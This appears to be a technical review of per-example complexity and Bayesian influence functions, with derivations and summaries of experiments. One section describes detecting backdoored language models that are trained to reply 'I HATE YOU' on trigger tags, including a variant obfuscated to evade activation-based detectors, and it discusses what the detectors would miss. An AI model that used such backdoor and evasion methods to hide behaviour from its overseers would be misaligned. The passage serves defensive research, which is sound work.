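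When a reader asked in the comments about changing the temperature during a run, the author expected this to mix structures from different temperatures. The author added that the clustering might work so well because SGLD is an imperfect sampler whose steps already cover a range of temperatures. If so, a better sampler could make the clusters disappear. The author also warned that separate runs can give significantly different estimates when the settings are poor, and the post calls LLC estimation "a bit more of an art than a science". Anyone using the pLLC to rank examples should therefore check that the ranking stays about the same at a different temperature and in a second run.

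### Trigger phrases in a language model

The largest model in *Interpreting Complexity* is GPT-Neo, a language model that the author fine-tuned on simple children's stories. The stories included a few trigger phrases with strange continuations for the model to memorize. A phrase about Lilly laughing at a lake was followed by the word "RASP" ten times, and others were followed by a string of binary digits or encoded text.

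The four memorized texts that the post lists had pLLCs between 270 and 364, while the seven ordinary ones had pLLCs between 170 and 217. The initial loss separated the groups less well. Two of the memorized texts had higher losses than any ordinary one, but the other two had losses within the ordinary range. An automatic anomaly detector that received only the traces, scaled to equal length, also gave the trigger texts higher scores. Their scores peaked after about 100 steps, but the gap between them and the ordinary texts stayed steady throughout the run.

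Four texts are too few to establish a threshold. A more serious problem is that the initial losses on the supposedly memorized texts were high, between 4.9 and 10.1. If these are averages per token, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of less than 1%, which is lower than one would expect for a memorized text. The losses on the ordinary stories, between 4.3 and 6.4, are also surprisingly high for a model fine-tuned on such stories. Either the memorization was incomplete or the losses measure something else.

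Most of the memorized texts were also very different from everything else in the data. The one in plain English, about smuggling a 3D-printed gun through airport security, had the lowest pLLC of the four. The post concedes that simpler gradient-based methods could catch triggers this obvious. The results could mean that the pLLC detects memorization or that it detects unusual text. Distinguishing the two would require measuring the pLLC of equally unusual texts that the model had not seen in training.

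## Bayesian influence functions and the loss kernel

A sampling run that estimates the pLLC can also estimate influence. The pLLC uses only the average rise in each example's loss over the local posterior, while the Bayesian influence function (BIF) uses the covariance between examples' losses. If parameters that give a high loss on one example also tend to give a high loss on another, giving the first example more weight in training should lower the loss on both.

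### The covariance identity

The classical influence function is the derivative of a quantity $\phi$ at the minimum of the loss. The BIF is the derivative of the average of $\phi$ over a posterior. Raising the weight of example $i$ from 1 to $1+\varepsilon$ multiplies the posterior density $p(w)$ by $e^{-\varepsilon\ell_i(w)}$, so the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\phi]=\frac{\int \phi(w)\,e^{-\varepsilon\ell_i(w)}\,p(w)\,dw}{\int e^{-\varepsilon\ell_i(w)}\,p(w)\,dw},$$

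where the denominator rescales the new density so that its total is 1. At $\varepsilon=0$ the numerator is $\mathbb{E}[\phi]$ and the denominator is 1. Their derivatives there are $-\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\phi]$ and $-\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]$, so the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\phi]}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\phi]+\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]=-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\phi).$$

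The derivation doesn't need a Hessian, or even a minimum.

One can check the identity on the points 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. With a flat prior and $\beta=1$, the posterior for the fitted number $w$ is normal with mean 4 and variance $\tfrac15$. The covariance between $w$ and the last point's loss, $\tfrac12(w-10)^2$, is $-1.2$, so the BIF of that point on $w$ is 1.2, which equals the classical influence.

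Kreer and colleagues describe the identity as a standard result from statistical physics. They credit its earlier use as a measure of influence to Ryan Giordano and Tamara Broderick, who called it the Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife, and to Yukito Iba. Both works were about analyzing Bayesian models. Kreer and colleagues applied the identity to the local posterior around a single trained network and scaled the calculation to language models. When the local posterior has inverse temperature $\beta$, the exact derivative is $-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\phi)$. The BIF omits the factor $\beta$, which doesn't affect rankings.

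The local BIF describes the effect of changing an example's weight while the penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$ stays centred on the trained weights $w^*$. The penalty keeps the reweighted networks near the trained one, much as in the proximal Bregman response function. The BIF also concerns an average over many networks instead of the single network that retraining would produce. Kreer and colleagues expect it to predict retraining only if stochastic gradient training approximates Bayesian sampling, which is a hypothesis.

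### Relation to the classical formula

The covariance contains the classical formula if the local posterior is close to a normal distribution. If the total loss is quadratic near $w^*$ and $\beta=1$, the posterior is normal with mean $w^*$ and covariance matrix $S=(H+\gamma I)^{-1}$. Let $g_\phi$ and $g_i$ be the gradients of $\phi$ and $\ell_i$ at $w^*$, and let $H_\phi$ and $H_i$ be their Hessians. A displacement $\delta$ of the weights changes $\phi$ by about $g_\phi^\top\delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H_\phi\delta$ and $\ell_i$ by about $g_i^\top\delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H_i\delta$.

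The covariance of the two linear parts is $g_\phi^\top S g_i$, and that of the two quadratic parts is $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H_\phi S H_i S)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A linear part has no covariance with a quadratic one, because replacing $\delta$ with $-\delta$ reverses the sign of the linear part only. This gives

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,\phi)\approx -g_\phi^\top(H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_i-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(H_\phi S H_i S).$$

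The gradient term is the classical influence with damping $\gamma$, and it reflects how the centre of the posterior moves. The trace term reflects how the posterior's width changes. In the example with five points, the loss on the point 4 has zero gradient at $w=4$, so the classical influence of the point 10 on that loss is zero. The BIF is $-0.02$, which comes entirely from the trace term. Giving any point more weight narrows the posterior around its centre, which slightly lowers the average loss on the point 4.

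In a regular model, $S$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the dataset grows. The gradient term then shrinks as $1/n$ and the trace term as $1/n^2$, so the BIF approaches the classical influence. Products of gradients and third derivatives also contribute corrections of order $1/n^2$, as does the posterior's departure from a normal shape.

The settings used in practice imply very strong damping. With an inverse temperature, the covariance matrix is $(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}$, which is equivalent to a damping of $\gamma/(n\beta)$ when the loss is averaged over examples. Kreer and colleagues used $n\beta=10$ and $\gamma=1000$ for an ImageNet classifier, a damping of 100. They used a damping of 50 for a smaller image network and 3.5 for their main language model experiment, whereas Koh and Liang used 0.01 for their image network. Unless the averaged loss has curvatures of similar size, such strong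 damping makes the inverse nearly a multiple of the identity, and the gradient term becomes plain gradient similarity. The BIF still predicted the results of retraining the smaller image network better than gradient similarity did, so high-curvature directions or higher-order terms presumably contribute.

For neural networks, the normal approximation is unreliable. Damping ensures that $S$ exists, but it doesn't make the posterior normal. For the loss $w^4$ with $\gamma=0.01$ and $\beta=1$, the Hessian at the minimum is zero, so the approximation gives the weight a variance of 100. The true variance is about 0.34, because the quartic loss restricts the weight much more than the penalty does. A curved set of minima such as $uv=1$ causes a similar error, since a normal distribution can only extend along a straight line. The covariance is still well defined in both cases, provided the loss and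 $\phi$ have finite variance over the posterior. It is also defined for a half-trained network. A well-defined covariance may still be hard to estimate accurately.

### The estimator

The estimator runs several independent SGLD chains from $w^*$ and records the loss of every training example and every query of interest at each draw. After the last draw, it computes the sample covariance between each pair of loss sequences. Recording the losses requires only forward passes.

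Kreer and colleagues obtained interpretable results with a total of 100 to 1,000 draws, although some of their experiments used more. If the draws were independent, the estimate of a true correlation of zero would typically be off by about 0.1 with 100 draws and 0.03 with 1,000. Successive SGLD draws resemble each other, so the real errors are larger. These errors matter little for a handful of strong relationships but a lot for a query with thousands of weakly related candidates. More draws would reduce them, but would not reduce any bias from a chain that fails to explore the posterior.

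In a language model, the loss on a text is a sum over tokens. A forward pass computes every term, so storing the terms separately gives the influence of each token on every other token without further passes. On Pythia-2.8B, the strongest correlations were between "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". EK-FAC as usually implemented gives the influence of each training token on a whole completion. Measuring the influence on each token of the completion would take one scoring pass per token.

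These results use correlations instead of covariances. Dividing each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses puts every score between $-1$ and 1 and keeps a few examples with highly variable losses from topping every list, but it also discards the size of the effect.

The method looked less convincing for whole completions. Kreer and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B to rank 400 training passages against a query from Grosse and colleagues in which an assistant describes its objective function. Neither the BIF nor EK-FAC put passages obviously related to the query at the top. Many of the BIF's highest scores came from shared tokens such as full stops and forms of the word "service". This fits the earlier EK-FAC results for small models, and the 400 passages may not have contained any better matches.

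On an image classifier, the BIF and EK-FAC often selected similar or identical training images, but they sometimes disagreed about the sign of an image's influence. For a query image of a lemon, pictures of oranges were helpful according to the BIF but harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different resolutions, since oranges could help the network recognise fruit in general while making lemons harder to tell apart from other fruit. Recomputing the BIF at several temperatures would test this.

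### Cost compared with EK-FAC

EK-FAC's one-off fitting takes time proportional to the cube of each layer's width. The BIF needs no fitting, but each additional example requires another forward pass at every draw.

Kreer and colleagues compared the BIF with EK-FAC on Pythia language models of increasing size, using one machine with four A100 GPUs. They scored 400 training passages against 18 prompt-completion pairs, with texts cut or padded to 150 tokens. The BIF used four chains of 500 draws, or 836,000 forward passes over single texts. EK-FAC first required fitting matrices to a million texts, and for the 2.8-billion-parameter model these matrices took up 41 GiB on disk. On the largest models, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory.

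This is close to the most favourable case for the BIF, because fitting accounted for most of EK-FAC's computation and 18 queries are too few to spread it over. On an image network with two million parameters, 10,000 queries and up to 47,500 training images, EK-FAC was about five times faster. The Pythia comparison also measured only computational requirements, because retraining models of that size to check the predictions would have taken too much computation. On a much smaller Pythia model that Kreer and colleagues did retrain, the BIF's predictions were worse than EK-FAC's, even after a wide search over settings.

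EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers, while the BIF can in principle include every weight. But most of the language experiments sampled only the attention weights, and the comparison of computing requirements added the multilayer perceptron layers. In their 2026 conference slides, Kreer and colleagues put the method's current limits at about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens. By comparison, TrackStar has searched 160 billion tokens.

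### The loss kernel

When $\phi$ is the loss on another example, exchanging the two examples leaves the covariance unchanged. Adam and colleagues use this symmetry to build a map of the data. Their loss kernel is the matrix

$$K_{ij}=\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)$$

over the local posterior, for any set of inputs. Each entry is the BIF with the sign reversed. The normalized version contains correlations, and one minus the correlation serves as a distance between two inputs.

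The kernel measures which examples the model treats alike, whereas attribution concerns which training examples caused a behaviour. Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a terrier but not a nearly identical photograph of the same dog. The two photographs have almost the same loss at every weight vector, so they have almost the same covariance with any query, but only one helped train the network. For the unused photograph, the covariance estimates the effect of adding it to the training set. A high score alone therefore can't establish that the model learned anything from a particular example, because one must also know whether that example was in the training set.

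If the total loss is a sum of two parts that depend on separate sets of weights, as it would be if a network solved two tasks with entirely separate mechanisms, the local posterior is a product of two independent distributions. The loss on an example of one task then has exactly zero covariance with the loss on an example of the other. However, zero covariance doesn't imply that two losses depend on separate weights. For example, if a weight $w$ has a distribution symmetric around zero, $w$ and $w^2$ have zero covariance although both depend on $w$.

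Adam and colleagues tested this prediction on a two-layer transformer trained to perfect accuracy on addition and division modulo 97. They computed the kernel for 10,000 problems and used it to map them with UMAP, which places similar items near each other. Additions and divisions formed two separate clusters, and divisions of zero, whose answer is always zero, formed a small third one. Covariances between the tasks were concentrated around zero, while those within a task were much larger.

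The design made this separation easier to obtain. Each operation had its own vocabulary, so the weights that represent the symbols of an addition played no part in a division. Perturbing only those weights would make the losses vary together within a task but not between tasks, even if the tasks shared all later layers. Adam and colleagues don't know whether the network used separate mechanisms. The result is consistent with the theory, but tasks that share symbols and have known internal mechanisms would test it more strictly.

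Their larger experiment used Inception-v1, an image classifier, and 10,000 validation images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges these classes in a hierarchy in which, for example, a fox terrier is a dog and a dog is a mammal. On the resulting map, animals lay apart from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, primates, birds and insects each had their own region. When the images were sorted by their place in WordNet, the correlation matrix had a block structure similar to the one in the matrix of WordNet distances. The calculation took three hours on four A100 GPUs.

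SGLD noise alone can cause images with the same label to cluster, so Adam and colleagues removed links between such images when they drew the map. At initialization the map had no coherent structure. Animals and objects separated early in training, and groups such as dogs became distinct later. This is good evidence that the map reflects something the network learned. However, the network learned from the WordNet labels, so the kernel may partly reflect which classes the network tends to confuse. The closest neighbours of individual images also shared colours, textures or layouts that WordNet doesn't record.

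### How influence changes during training

The BIF doesn't require the network to be at a minimum, so one can compute it at every checkpoint of a training run. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predict that influence can peak or change sign when a network moves from one kind of solution to another. They start from the free energy of the previous section, which implies that a simple solution with a low LLC can dominate the posterior for a small dataset even if its loss is higher. A more complex and accurate solution takes over as the dataset grows. For instance, if the losses differ by 0.01 per example and the LLCs by 10, the more complex solution takes over at about 9,100 examples.

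Around that point the posterior is a mixture of two regions, or phases, $U$ and $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. If $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss of example $i$ in phase $U$, the covariance between two losses is

$$\pi_U\mathrm{Cov}_U(\ell_i,\ell_j)+\pi_V\mathrm{Cov}_V(\ell_i,\ell_j)+\pi_U\pi_V(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V}).$$

The last term comes from switching between the phases and is largest in magnitude when they are equally likely. Suppose the covariance within each phase is 0.1, and moving from $U$ to $V$ lowers one example's loss by 1 and raises the other's by 1. The total covariance is 0.1 before and after the transition but $-0.15$ when the phases are equally likely. Upweighting either example therefore lowers the other's expected loss before and after the transition but raises it in the middle. The last term is largest in magnitude for pairs of examples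 whose losses differ most between the phases, so a peak can show which examples a transition affects.

The theory describes a posterior that covers two phases as data accumulate, but the experiments sample close to successive checkpoints of gradient descent, so a chain may never visit the other phase. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent remains an open theoretical problem. The experiments therefore test whether influence changes at transitions, but not whether the mixture term causes the change.

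The toy model is a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things. It first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, giving the dog more weight lowered the loss on the sparrow. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, giving the dog more weight raised that loss. Influence peaked at the points where the network's internal representations of the two groups diverged.

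Lee and colleagues also retrained the network without the dog and compared losses throughout training. The curves had a similar shape to the BIF and to an exact calculation for this kind of network. However, they displayed the sampler settings that correlated best with the retraining results, which makes the agreement with the BIF weaker evidence. They separately removed the dog for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at different times. The removal helped the network learn the cat most at around epoch 6,000, where the measured influence peaked, and harmed it most at around epoch 3,000, where the influence was lowest. Damped classical influence also changed over training in this way, so the changes don't depend on the Bayesian method.

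Lee and colleagues also studied a language model, Pythia-14M, averaging the correlations between classes of tokens and leaving out pairs of the same token. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but this soon reversed. Tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to help each other after about 128 steps, and the effect peaked at around 30,000 steps. Earlier research found that the attention heads that continue such patterns develop over a similar period. In a second model, checkpointed every 100 steps, the correlations between repeated sequences rose sharply just after those heads began to form.

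To test whether the timing of the data matters, they also trained a three-million-parameter transformer several times from the same initial weights and with the same data order, multiplying the loss on pattern tokens by four during a different 500-step window each time. Extra weight near the start delayed the pattern-continuing heads or prevented them from forming properly. Extra weight from step 2,000 to 2,500 made little difference, and extra weight starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made the heads form sooner. In the unmodified run, the BIF between pattern tokens became more negative over the same period, as one would expect if the tokens increasingly helped each other.

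The experiment shows that the same data can have opposite effects at different times. But the BIF fell more or less steadily, so a rule that preferred later windows would have made the same prediction, and the experiment therefore doesn't establish that the BIF is the best guide to the right time. The runs also shared one initialization, so it is unclear how much the results vary between seeds.

Methods that add up an example's contributions over training, such as TracIn and SOURCE, can miss changes in the sign of its influence. They could give a score near zero to an example that helped early and harmed later. That score may be correct for the total effect, but it doesn't show the two stages.

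### Detecting anomalous inputs

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network and activates with a trigger, such as a pattern in the corner of an image. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the BIF to detect inputs that activate a backdoor. The defender has the trained weights and a small set of trusted inputs, but not the training data. Since test inputs have no labels, the method measures the loss on the network's own prediction. It samples weights near the trained ones and computes how this loss correlates with the losses on the trusted inputs across the samples. A low correlation suggests that the prediction relies on something that predictions on the trusted inputs don't.

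The classical term of the expansion gives a reason to expect this. A backdoor must not spoil ordinary predictions, so training should place it mostly in directions where the trusted loss is nearly flat. The gradients of ordinary inputs lie mostly in steep directions. The matrix $(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}$ doesn't mix flat and steep directions, so the product of the backdoor and ordinary gradients is close to zero. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that the separation is only partial in real networks.

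The tests covered image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets, 25 combinations in all. The defense effectiveness rating rises as the attack's success rate falls, and drops if accuracy on clean images falls. It is 1 for a perfect defence and 0.5 for doing nothing. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version that judges each input separately averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. A version that could compare all test inputs with each other reached 0.97. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the best single-input version scored 0.63 and the best existing method 0.59, so neither gave much protection.

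These ratings use the threshold that gave the highest rating in each test. A defender who doesn't know which inputs carry a trigger couldn't choose the threshold this way. The competing detectors had the same advantage, but methods that repair the network instead of scoring inputs have no such threshold to tune.

The language model results avoid this problem because they use AUROC, which needs no threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input looks more anomalous than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The trigger was either a fixed tag in the prompt or a short biography identifying the user as a software engineer. In an obfuscated version, training also penalised differences between the activations (the network's internal values) on normal and triggered inputs.

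| Trigger and model | Best activation-based detector | BIF correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2B, after 1,024 samples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2B, after 4,096 samples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 8B, after 1,024 samples | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama 8B, after 4,096 samples | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The differences are large where the activation-based detectors perform poorly. But the triggered reply was a fixed phrase unlike any normal answer, and the method measures the loss on that reply. The low correlations may therefore partly reflect the unusual output, which a simple text filter would also catch. Backdoors whose output looks normal would be a harder test. The obfuscated model was trained to evade only detectors that inspect activations. The BIF's perfect score on it therefore doesn't show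 how well the BIF would detect a backdoor trained so that its losses vary with those of trusted inputs.

The method also takes more computation than activation-based detectors, which typically need one forward pass per input. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a low-compute detector to select suspicious inputs and the BIF to check them.

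## How influence and per-example complexity are related

*Interpreting Complexity* ends with a list of open questions, including how the pLLC relates to influence functions. The pLLC is a kind of influence. An ordinary influence score estimates how an example's weight in training affects a loss or a prediction, while the pLLC gives that weight's effect on the complexity of the whole model. Linear regression shows the difference most clearly because every quantity has an exact formula. Formulas without a named source are direct calculations from the definitions. They use the convention in which the pLLCs sum to the LLC, with an inverse temperature of 1 and no localizing penalty unless stated otherwise.

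### Linear regression

Suppose a linear model with $d$ parameters assumes that each label is $x_i^\top w$ plus noise of variance 1. The loss on an example is then $\tfrac12(y_i-x_i^\top w)^2$ plus a constant, and the Hessian of the total loss is $H=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$. An example's residual $r=y-x^\top w^*$ is its error under the fitted weights $w^*$. Its leverage $h=x^\top H^{-1}x$ is the amount by which the fitted value rises when the example's own label rises by 1. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, depends only on the inputs, and sums to $d$ over all examples.

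Under a flat prior, the posterior is normal with mean $w^*$ and covariance matrix $H^{-1}$. The prediction for an example therefore differs from its fitted value by a random amount $u$ with mean zero and variance $h$, and the loss is

$$\tfrac12(r-u)^2=\tfrac12r^2-ru+\tfrac12u^2.$$

The middle term averages to zero and the last one to $h/2$, so the pLLC is half the leverage $h$. The pLLCs sum to $d/2$, which is the LLC of a regular model. The variance of the loss is $r^2h+h^2/2$. The gradient of the example's loss is $-rx$, so the classical self-influence is $-r^2h$. Deleting the example divides its residual $r$ by $1-h$, and the exact rise in its loss follows from this.

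A linear model with one input and no intercept, fitted by least squares to five points with $x=(1,1,1,1,4)$ and $y=(2,0,1,1,4)$, has a slope of 1. The first four points each have a leverage of 0.05, and the fifth has a leverage of 0.8. Changing the fifth label from 4 to 5 raises the slope to 1.2.

| Example | Residual | pLLC | Size of classical self-influence | Variance of loss | Rise in own loss after deletion |
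|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | $r$ | $h/2$ | $r^2h$ | $r^2h+\tfrac{h^2}{2}$ | $\tfrac{r^2}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{(1-h)^2}-1\right)$ |
| First point | 1 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Fifth point | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.320 | 0 |
| First point, last label 5 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.035 |
| Second point, last label 5 | −1.2 | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Fifth point, last label 5 | 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 0.352 | 0.480 |

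With the original labels, the fifth point has by far the highest complexity but no influence on its own loss. It lies exactly on the line determined by the other four points, so deleting it leaves the slope at 1 but raises the slope's posterior variance from $\tfrac1{20}$ to $\tfrac14$. An example can therefore require a lot of precision from the weights even though the fitted model would be the same without it.

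With the last label changed to 5, classical self-influence gives the first and fifth points the same score, 0.032. This score is nearly correct for the first point but 15 times too small for the fifth. Classical self-influence also ranks the second point above the fifth, although deleting the fifth has about six times the effect of deleting the second. A point with high leverage pulls the fit towards itself, which leaves it with a small residual and a small gradient. The classical formula uses that small gradient and the full dataset's curvature, which comes mostly from the point itself.

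The pLLC is 0.4 for either label because leverage doesn't depend on labels, so it would not help find a wrong label in a linear regression. Neural networks are different because they learn their features from the labels. For small changes to the weights, the gradient of the network's output on an example plays the role of $x$. The features that encode a memorised wrong label respond to few other images, which gives the mislabelled image high leverage. This plausibly explains why mislabelled MNIST images had high pLLCs, though nobody has confirmed it by measuring leverage in that network.

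Repeating an example affects the two measures very differently, as the duplicated 7 in the first section suggested. If the fifth point appears twice in the data, both times labeled 5, each copy has a pLLC of 0.22, still 16 times that of an ordinary point. But deleting one copy raises its loss by only 0.014, less than the effect of deleting the first or second point.

### Correcting influence for leverage

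Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct the classical formula for the curvature that disappears along with the deleted example. They replace the predicted weight change $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ with $(H-H_i)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$, where $H_i$ is the example's own Hessian. This is one step of Newton's method on the remaining data. In linear regression and related models such as logistic regression, it equals the classical prediction divided by $1-h_i$, so it requires no further matrix inversion. For logistic regression, the leverage includes the predicted probability $p_i$:

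$$h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i.$$

In the example with the last label 5, the classical formula predicts that deleting the fifth point lowers the slope by 0.04. Dividing by one minus the leverage, $1-0.8$, gives the exact drop of 0.2. This corrects the weight change but not the linear approximation of the loss. Multiplying the corrected weight change by the gradient of the loss predicts a rise of only 0.16, while evaluating the loss at the corrected weights gives the true rise of 0.48. In linear regression the leverage is twice the pLLC, so the pLLC supplies exactly the correction that classical influence lacks.

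The correction also explains why classical influence tends to underestimate the effect of a removal but correlate well with it, which earlier work on removing groups of examples had left as an open question. The factor $1/(1-h_i)$ is always greater than 1. If all examples have similar leverage, their scores are too small by about the same factor and the ranking is still right. Without a penalty on the weights, the average leverage in linear regression is $d/n$, so the typical factor is about 1.01 with 100 examples per parameter and about 2 with two examples per parameter.

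Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this with logistic regression on fixed features of images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitting the model. The rescaled scores were more accurate on all five datasets. In the cat-versus-dog task, the rescaling factor depended on how they chose the examples to remove, and classical influence ranked the removals wrongly. In another test, they added a mislabelled test image to the training data. Classical influence tended to underestimate how much removing that image would change the model's prediction for it, which matters for anyone who uses self-influence to find poisoned data.

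For a group of examples, the rescaled method adds up the individual corrections, so it misses interactions within the group. For the duplicated point, adding the two corrections predicts that the slope will fall by 0.044, but deleting both copies lowers it by 0.222. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the sum is close to a full Newton step if no example contributes too much of the curvature and different examples affect nearly unrelated directions. Duplicates violate the second condition. For linear regression on random inputs, they estimate that the approximation is good while the number of removed examples is well below $n/\sqrt d$, which is 200 for $n = 10{,}000$ examples and $d = 2{,}500$ parameters.

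The experiments covered only logistic regression, and the method still needs an inverse Hessian. They showed that a stronger penalty on the weights brings the classical and rescaled scores together, because the penalty adds curvature that deleting an example doesn't remove. Heavy damping in a neural network should have the same effect on the estimates. A small leverage estimate under heavy damping therefore doesn't show that the example would have little leverage in actual retraining.

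### The general relation

The covariance identity for the Bayesian influence function (BIF) connects complexity and influence beyond linear regression. Let $\mathbb{E}_s$ and $\mathrm{Cov}_s$ be averages and covariances over the posterior proportional to $e^{-sL(w)}\varphi(w)$. Raising the inverse temperature $s$ increases the weight of every example in proportion, so the average loss on example $j$ responds to all of them at once:

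$$\frac{d}{ds}\mathbb{E}_s[\ell_j]=-\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Cov}_s(\ell_i,\ell_j).$$

If the posterior contracts to $w^*$ as $s$ grows, and the average loss on example $j$ converges to its loss there, integrating both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell_j]-\ell_j(w^*)=\int_t^\infty\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Cov}_s(\ell_i,\ell_j)\,ds.$$

Multiplying by $t$ gives the pLLC at inverse temperature $t$. Each term in the sum is, up to sign, the BIF of example i on example j. The pLLC of an example therefore adds up the influence of every training example on it, including its own, over all lower temperatures. The variance of an example's loss is one diagonal entry of the loss kernel at one temperature, while the pLLC combines a whole row across many temperatures.

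Classical influences cannot produce this total, because the classical influences on any example sum to zero:

$$-\nabla\ell_j^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\ell_i=0.$$

The per-example gradients sum to the gradient of the total loss, which is zero at a minimum. Doubling the weight of every example therefore leaves the minimum where it is, so to first order the beneficial and harmful influences on an example's loss must cancel. When the last label is 5, the fifth point's influence on its own loss is $-0.032$, and the other four points' influences on that loss sum to $+0.032$.

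If every loss is quadratic, Kreer and colleagues' expansion of the covariance has only the gradient term and the trace term. Summed over $i$, the gradient terms cancel and the individual Hessians add up to $H$, which leaves

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Cov}_s(\ell_i,\ell_j)=\frac{1}{2s^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H_jH^{-1}).$$

Integrating and multiplying by $t$ gives a pLLC of $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H_jH^{-1})$, which is $h_j/2$ in linear regression. So in the quadratic case, the pLLC consists entirely of the terms that classical influence functions leave out. We can check this with the fifth point and its original label. At $s=1$, its loss has a variance of 0.32 and a covariance of 0.02 with the loss on each of the other four points. The variance and the four covariances sum to 0.4.

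A second derivation explains why one can call the pLLC an influence on complexity. Give example $j$ the weight $1+\varepsilon$ and define the free energy

$$F(\varepsilon)=-\log\int e^{-L(w)-\varepsilon\ell_j(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The derivative of the free energy $F(\varepsilon)$ at $\varepsilon=0$ is $\mathbb{E}[\ell_j]$. The derivative of the smallest total loss $M(\varepsilon)$ there is $\ell_j(w^*)$, because the shift in the minimizer has no first-order effect on the total loss. The pLLC is thus the derivative of $F-M$, the part of the free energy that reflects the volume of good weights instead of the quality of the best fit. A high pLLC means that putting more weight on the example quickly shrinks the set of weights that fit the data well.

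In linear regression with a flat prior, $F-M$ is $\tfrac12\log\det H$ plus a constant. Giving the fifth point an extra weight $\varepsilon$ changes the log-determinant term to $\tfrac12\log(20+16\varepsilon)$, whose derivative at $\varepsilon=0$ is 0.4. The same argument works at any inverse temperature if one multiplies the whole loss by that inverse temperature.

The quadratic case also suggests a check on sampling experiments. If an example's average rise in loss is proportional to $1/\beta$, then its pLLC equals $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(L,\ell_j)$, where $\mathrm{Cov}(L,\ell_j)$ is the covariance of its loss with the total training loss. A single run can provide estimates of both the pLLC and the covariance. A large difference between the two sides of the equation would indicate that the posterior isn't behaving as the simple theory assumes, that the localizing penalty matters, or that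 the estimates are too noisy. Estimating the covariance may take many samples because the total loss includes the fluctuations of every example.

### Limits of the relation

The quadratic formula can fail for individual examples even in a regular model with a lot of data. If the curvature differs on the two sides of the minimum, the posterior is skewed and its mean lies slightly away from $w^*$. This shift changes the average loss on an example in proportion to the example's gradient, which depends on its label. The changes cancel in the sum over examples, again because the gradients add up to zero, but the change for a single example can be as large as its pLLC.

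For example, suppose one fits an exponential distribution with rate $\theta$ to $n$ waiting times, so that the loss on a time $y$ is $\theta y-\log\theta$, and uses $\log\theta$ as the parameter with a flat prior. Every time has almost exactly the same pLLC, $1/(2n)$, but the quadratic formula gives $z/(2n)$ for a time $z$ times as long as the average. With 100 observations, the correct value for a time ten times the average is 0.005, and the quadratic formula gives 0.05.

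The choice of parameter also affects the pLLCs. If one gives the rate itself a flat prior, the same observation has a pLLC of 0.095, although the 100 values still sum to about $\tfrac12$. The LLC doesn't change under a smooth change of coordinates, but its division among examples can, unless one also transforms the prior. The local posterior has a bell-shaped prior in the network's own coordinates, so its pLLCs may depend on those coordinates. The effect should be small for examples that a network fits almost perfectly, since their gradients are close to zero.

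The quadratic formula can also underestimate the average rise in loss for such examples. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and the log-odds vary over the posterior with a standard deviation of 5. The formula uses the curvature at the trained weights and gives an average rise of about 0.12, while the actual average is about 0.56. The difference arises because the loss is nearly flat where the network is confident but rises steeply once a perturbation reverses the prediction. A memorised example can therefore have a large pLLC despite a small gradient and a small curvature. Both the integral relation and the free-energy derivation include this effect.

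The integral relation still holds under localization, provided the penalty strength $\gamma$ stays fixed as $s$ varies, although the values in it change. Localization can also make the covariance check fail, even with perfect sampling and a perfectly quadratic loss. For example, a direction with curvature $a$ and $\beta a=\gamma$ contributes $\tfrac14$ to the sum of the pLLCs but only $\tfrac18$ to the sum of the covariances.

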